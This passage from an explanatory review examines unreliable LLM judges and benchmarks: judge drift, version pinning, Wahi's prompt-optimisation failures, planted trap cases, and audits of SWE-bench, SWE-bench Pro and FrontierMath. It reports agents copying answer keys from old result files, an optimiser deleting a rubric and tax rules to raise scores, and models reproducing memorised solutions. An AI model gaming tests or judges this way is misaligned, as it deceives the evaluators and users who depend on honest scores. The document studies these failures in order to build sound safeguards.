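| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | +3.7 |
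| Ministral-8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| Mistral-24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | +3.7 |

The loss in the first column could have occurred even with up-to-date training data, because a stronger model's wrong answers may be harder to recognise, including for a judge that has seen many of them. When Singh and colleagues trained the Llama judge only to imitate good verdicts, it lost 4.1 points on newer answers, and fresh training data recovered only 0.3. With DPO, new data more than made up for the loss, so in that case the old data had made the judge less accurate.

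Updating a judge did little harm to its grading of older answers. Judges trained on newer answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on the older answers than judges trained on them. New questions were a bigger problem than new systems. Accuracy fell by up to 10.2 points on questions that had not appeared in training, even when the same models wrote the answers. An insurer that starts selling a new kind of policy may therefore need to retrain its judge even if it keeps the same assistant.

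These judges were small, and the models that wrote the answers date from 2024 and early 2025. A large general model that grades from instructions alone may age differently. It can still go out of date when a system learns to exploit its mistakes, as in Zhou's experiments, and new training data wouldn't necessarily fix that.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give three reasons why a rubric criterion can change its meaning during training while its wording stays the same. The system starts writing different kinds of answers, it learns to satisfy the wording without the intention, or the evaluator itself changes. They propose tracking a fixed set of answers with the measure

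drift = 1 − correlation between the current scores and the initial scores.

This measure can detect only the third cause. If the evaluator stays the same, its scores for the fixed answers stay the same, and drift is zero apart from random variation, whatever the system has learned. The measure also misses a uniform shift in scores. Suppose a judge first gives four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and later gives them 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The correlation is perfect, so drift is zero, but with a pass mark of 0.6 only one answer passes instead of two. Li's test would detect that shift but could miss a reordering, so the two would complement each other. Shan and Shao note that their measure still needs testing on real data.

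### A result that disappeared within weeks

A changing evaluator can also undermine published research. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a strong effect that disappeared when the experiment was rerun a month later.

Liu tested whether an agent's preferences for certain answer styles, learned on text tasks, would carry over to visual tasks. The agent could answer in 11 styles, such as working step by step or using analogies. A GPT-4o judge compared the answers with step-by-step ones, and the agent then used winning styles more often and losing styles less often. On the measure used, 0 means the earlier training had no effect, and anything above 0.5 counts as a strong effect. In May 2026, the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June, with the same procedure and the same dated version of GPT-4o, all eight runs gave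 exactly 0.

Liu concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model, but the evidence doesn't establish this because the requests went through an intermediary company. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment through another intermediary and found the strong effect again, averaging 1.25 over five runs. Liu calls a run through the second intermediary an official replication in one place, but writes elsewhere that nobody attempted an official replication.

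Eight results of exactly zero are also suspicious. The measure would be zero if the judge's verdicts never reached the agent, because the agent would then keep its initial preferences throughout. In another of Liu's experiments, a GPT-4o batch had zero preference and zero accuracy, and Liu excluded it as a data fault. A similar fault may have occurred in June.

The measurement was unreliable whatever the cause, and a paper based only on the June runs would have reported the opposite of one based only on the May runs. If Liu had also sent the judge the same few dozen comparisons each month, the results would have shown whether its verdicts had changed or weren't arriving at all.

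### What pinning a version solves

Developers can *pin* a judge by requesting a dated version of a model instead of a general name that the provider may redirect to a newer one. This prevents the most common kind of silent change and lets other researchers request the same version.

Pinning a version doesn't guarantee that it will stay available. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores across five changes of model version. All five made the scoring stricter or more lenient, with no consistent direction. During the study, the provider withdrew one of the judges, Sonnet 4, from accounts like the researchers'. They found out within hours because they regularly repeated a fixed set of test requests.

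A dated model name also doesn't prove that the provider has changed nothing. Zhang and Yang treat their GPT results as only descriptive for this reason, and Zhu and Zhang got different rankings from identical requests sent on the same day. Running an open model on one's own server gives much more control, though not perfect repeatability.

Li's judge became stricter when only its instructions changed and the model stayed the same. The insurer should therefore store the prompt, the rubric, the settings and the code that reads the scores together with the model's version.

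A pinned judge can still go out of date, and keeping it fixed gives a system in training more time to learn its weaknesses. The insurer will eventually replace its judge, by choice or because the provider withdraws it. Before the old version becomes unavailable, the insurer has to run both versions on the anchors and on a newly labelled sample of recent answers.

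## Reports from production systems and public benchmarks

Researchers who run an experiment usually know which fault they are looking for, but developers of a working product have to find out which parts are wrong, and these can include the judge, the labels and the software that reads the judge's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports what went wrong over several months with programs that rewrite prompts automatically.

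Wahi used ten test suites. Nine covered contract tasks, such as checking clauses against a company's rules. In these, a language model rewrote an AI agent's prompt in a loop to raise the agent's pass rate. In the tenth, a judge rated code quality from 1 to 5, and the loop rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings.

### A deleted rubric, a leaked answer key and a wrong label

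An early version of the code loop "improved" the judge by deleting its rubric. The loop was supposed to reduce the judge's average error, meaning the average distance between its ratings and the reference ratings. It went wrong in five steps:

1. The model that rewrote the prompt replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder.
2. Without a rubric, the judge replied in ordinary prose and left out the fields for its ratings.
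3. The program that read the replies found no ratings and silently entered a 3 for every quality.
4. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because the original judge had given many 4s and 5s and a constant 3 was closer to the reference.
5. The loop kept the new prompt as the best version.

Average error has the same weakness as raw agreement. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 3, 4, 5 and 5. The generous judge gets the order roughly right, but its average error is 1.25. A judge that always answers 3, whatever the program, has an average error of only 0.5. Testing this second judge on an empty program would immediately expose the fault, because it would rate that program 3 as well.

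Agents passed all 47 cases in a contract suite by copying the expected answers word for word from the results of earlier evaluations. Those results were still in their working folders, and the agents had tools for opening files. When Wahi removed the tools and the old files, the pass rate fell to 68% (32 of 47). In five other suites, it fell from 100% to between 35% and 89%.

Wahi discovered the cheating because the answer key for one case was wrong. It said the agent should report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, but the agents gave it. The 68% may not exactly reflect the agents' true ability either, because in one of the clean runs they kept trying to call tools they no longer had, and four cases timed out.

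A wrong label caused a different kind of damage. Contract reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke the rules, and a program converted their records into labels. If a record didn't contain a particular piece of text, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement labelled this way lacked compulsory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted a false alarm. To prevent more such false alarms, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at checking contracts.

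Comparing a random sample of labels with the reviewers' comments would have revealed this. Held-out cases probably would not have, because they came from the same suite and the same program had labelled them.

### The full list of failures

Wahi sorts the failures into four classes. The paper speaks of eleven failures, but its list has twelve.

| Class | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | It rewards a tidy surface | A program that never released memory got 4 for robustness from the judge and 1 from an expert |
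| Judge | It ranks faults wrongly | It failed an agent for reporting an illegal 36-month term but not a stray semicolon |
| Judge | It accepts only one explanation | It rejected a correct explanation that lacked a standard phrase |
| Judge | It scores before it reasons | It wrote reasons to defend a score it had already given |
| Software and metrics | Missing ratings get a default value | The constant 3 |
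| Software and metrics | A new format causes a crash | Correct answers arrived as a list, and the scoring program couldn't read them |
| Software and metrics | Quotations must overlap by a fixed amount | Agents failed for quoting only the decisive sentence |
| Labels | An import program reverses them | The missing tax clauses |
| Labels | A case has an impossible answer | The full stop |
| Reward hacking | Agents read the answer key | 100% instead of 68% |
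| Reward hacking | The optimiser copies the judge's favourite words | The pass rate for explanations rose from 23% to 80% |
| Reward hacking | The judge's prompt fits only a few examples | 80% agreement on 15 examples, 52% on all 54 |

Some of these failures made the systems look worse than they were. The overlap rule, for example, divides the number of words two passages share by the number that occur in either, and requires a score of at least 0.5. If a reviewer marked a passage of 60 different words and the agent quoted only the 25 that mattered, the score is 25/60, or 0.42, and the agent fails.

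The judge's mistakes about code quality are harder to fix than a crash. One program contained passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge detected this error handling but rated it favorably as defensive, so instructing the judge to read more carefully would not have helped.

The optimiser raised the pass rate by adding a stock introduction full of words the judge rewarded to every explanation. Wahi calls the whole gain camouflage, because the agent got no better at finding faulty clauses. But some of the gain may have been deserved. If the judge had been rejecting good explanations for lacking a standard phrase, the original pass rate was too low, and the stock wording could have corrected some of those errors. Contract reviewers would have to read the explanations to find out how many it corrected.

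### Six attempts to improve a judge

Wahi tried to make the code judge agree better with the reference ratings of 54 software directories. In four rounds, Wahi changed what the judge should look for. The sixth prompt kept the rubric word for word but made the judge write its reasons before its score.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
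| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limit for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limit for a similar leak in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi attributes the result to the order in which a language model writes its output. A model that has already written "4" tends to produce reasons for a 4, whereas one that must give its reasons first can still arrive at a different score. The model may not follow a rubric, but it always conditions what it writes on what it has already written. Zhou's remedy also worked by fixing an order, making the judge solve the problem before it saw the system's answer.

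However, the numbers are small. The first five rounds differ by only two directories, and repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case. Round 6 gained five matches over round 5, but only three over the original prompt. By the coin-toss test used earlier, a net gain of five would happen by luck 3% of the time if it came from five gains and no losses, and 9% of the time if it came from seven gains and two losses. The fall in average error also supports the change, but Wahi ran each prompt only once and used a single family of models.

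The same judge also overfit its tuning examples. Wahi had tuned it on 15 directories, where it matched the reference on 12 (80%). Across all 54 directories, it matched on 28 (52%). If the 54 include those 15, it matched on only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

Some of that drop may not be overfitting, because the two groups had different kinds of labels. Senior engineers rated 15 directories, and a language model labeled the other 39. That model had been tuned on the engineers' ratings until it came within 0.3 points of them on average, so its error on the other directories may well be larger. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes could therefore be mistakes in the labels. Wahi concedes that the paper argues against this very arrangement, but says the alternative was no benchmark at all. Asking the engineers to rate ten or fifteen of the 39 would show how much of the drop was real.

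### The safeguards and who has the last word

After these failures, Wahi settled on a system called PROCTOR. One language model diagnoses why the agent failed, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of these models can open files, run tests or apply a change. A coordinating agent, which can, first runs mechanical checks on the draft. A draft that fails these checks can't go ahead, even if the Teacher would have approved it.

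| Safeguard | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | Agents run without file tools or old results | Some agents waste time on missing tools |
| Separated roles | The model that drafts a change can't approve or apply it | It gets up to three tries and remembers the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to please the Teacher |
| Mechanical checks | They limit the size of a change, keep the output format fixed and block instructions to read files or run commands | They catch only what somebody thought of |
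| Frozen held-out cases | The loop sees their overall pass rate but no details | Most of these sets have only four to eight cases |
| Unpassable cases | A perfect score triggers an investigation | A careful cheat could fail them on purpose |

Wahi argues that developers need language-model judges for open-ended work, but that a judge should be "demoted from oracle to advisor", so that its approval alone is never enough to change a system.

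PROCTOR achieves this for the Teacher, but less so for the judges that grade the agent's work. After applying a change, the coordinating agent reruns the training cases and keeps the change if the pass rate hasn't fallen. In the two suites with free-form answers, a language-model judge determines that pass rate. Judges also grade the explanations in the compliance suites. If a stock introduction gets higher grades from such a judge, it raises the pass rate, and a mechanical check would not reject it. The pass rate on held-out cases would rise too, because the same judge grades them. Only a grader outside the loop, such as a contract reviewer, could show that nothing had improved.

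Wahi counts 13 occasions in about fifty rounds of optimisation when an automatic safeguard stopped or reversed a change. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 89% to 33%. In three, the change told the agent to read files or run commands. In two, the change contained too many examples for the mechanical check, which allowed only one although the optimiser's instructions allowed three. The last two were the deleted rubric and an unpassable case that had been marked as passed. But Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught the deleted rubric, so the automatic checks probably missed at least one of the 13 at the time.

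The evidence that PROCTOR's improvements carry over to new cases is thin. In the largest suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones. Wahi regards this as the only result that supports a claim of generalisation.

Most of the suites had fewer than 20 cases, and almost every figure comes from a single run. Wahi collected the failures while working on other things, so the list can't show how common each one is. The systems run on internal infrastructure, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The case report is most useful as a list of faults to look for, especially faults in ordinary software, which studies of judges tend to leave out.

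### Planting a case that no honest system can pass

Wahi turned the accidental full stop into a method for setting a trap in an evaluator. The trap is similar to the passwords that security teams plant. Nobody has a reason to use these passwords, so any attempt to use one reveals an intruder.

Suppose the insurer adds a question about a policy with a deductible of €500 but writes €731 in the answer key. An honest assistant answers €500 and fails. An assistant that answers €731 has almost certainly seen the key. If an assistant answers €500 and still passes, the insurer also learns that the judge isn't comparing answers with the key.

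Without such a case, an honest assistant could also get a perfect score on a short test. With the planted case, it can't.

Checking the planted case itself is safer than waiting for a perfect total. An assistant that copies only half the answers would not reach 100%, but it might still copy the false one, and with several planted cases it is more likely to copy at least one. The insurer also has to leave these cases out of the reported pass rate and hide them from the optimiser. Otherwise the optimiser may try to correct the planted failure and teach the assistant a false deductible, much as it removed the tax rules.

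### Audits of SWE-bench

Public benchmarks contain faulty tests and labels too. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from the history of open-source projects. A model gets a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI selected the tasks from 1,699 in the original SWE-bench, each reviewed by three engineers, and released the set in 2024.

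In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many bad tasks had survived this review. The company audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

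In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description didn't ask for. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three problems, but its description mentioned only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

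The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and an unfair test is one reason for failing. But about 82 tasks were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit are perfect. That is above the 5–10% that the research institute Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still mentions that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

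OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, so it was also unlikely to find tests that accept bad solutions. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for such tests. Maintainers of the software projects reviewed solutions by five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with the original human solutions. They would have rejected about half of the models' solutions that had passed the tests. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so this doesn't mean that half of the solutions were wrong.

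OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced the parameter. These unfair tasks worked like Wahi's planted case, but less reliably, because a model can sometimes guess an obvious name.

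OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built by Scale AI. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advised against it. The post reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help, in which the most common fault was tests that barely checked the required behaviour. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another test wrongly expected "false" when checking whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4.

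OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, identifying 200 as broken (27% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken tasks (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

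Some of the broken tasks could still be passed. The best score had already reached 80.3%, and no model could have scored above 70% if 30% of the tasks had been impossible. Tests that check too little help explain this, and copying may too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

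OpenAI has an interest in how people judge these benchmarks because its models compete on them. But outsiders reached a similar conclusion about SWE-bench Pro first. A commenter on the LessWrong post also reported that an audit of the whole set found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That estimate is lower than OpenAI's, but it excludes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

### The correction of FrontierMath

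Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its answer key proved much less reliable than Epoch had thought. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

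Epoch AI published a corrected version on 12 June, after people had checked the flags. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The 147 faulty problems made up 42% of the original 350.

The errors had made the models look weaker than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version and the models' ranking stayed similar. A flawed answer key can therefore be good enough for comparing models but not for measuring how much they can do. Epoch had estimated, assuming a 10% error rate, that 20% of the problems were beyond the models of the time. Errors in 42% of the problems could account for all of that 20%.

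Epoch carried out this audit itself, and outsiders can hardly check it because only 12 problems are public. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the others. Keeping problems private protects them from ending up in training data, but it also lets fewer people look for mistakes. An outsider needed only a day to publish a list of faults in SWE-bench Pro.

### Who checks the auditing agents

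AI models helped with most of these audits, and the models' work needs checking too. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) studied people who used AI agents to look for harmful behaviour in shopping assistants. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. With this help, 71 auditors succeeded in 14.2% of their attacks, compared with 4.0% without it. But the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change, so an agent's mistake could easily end up in the final report.

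Park and colleagues then showed the results to four responsible AI practitioners and interviewed them. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the fault. They also wanted someone to evaluate and maintain the auditing agents. Four people are too few to represent the profession, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro shows why they might want the agents evaluated. OpenAI's engineers had to judge each task themselves before seeing the automatic analysis. They identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents identified it in only 4.1%.
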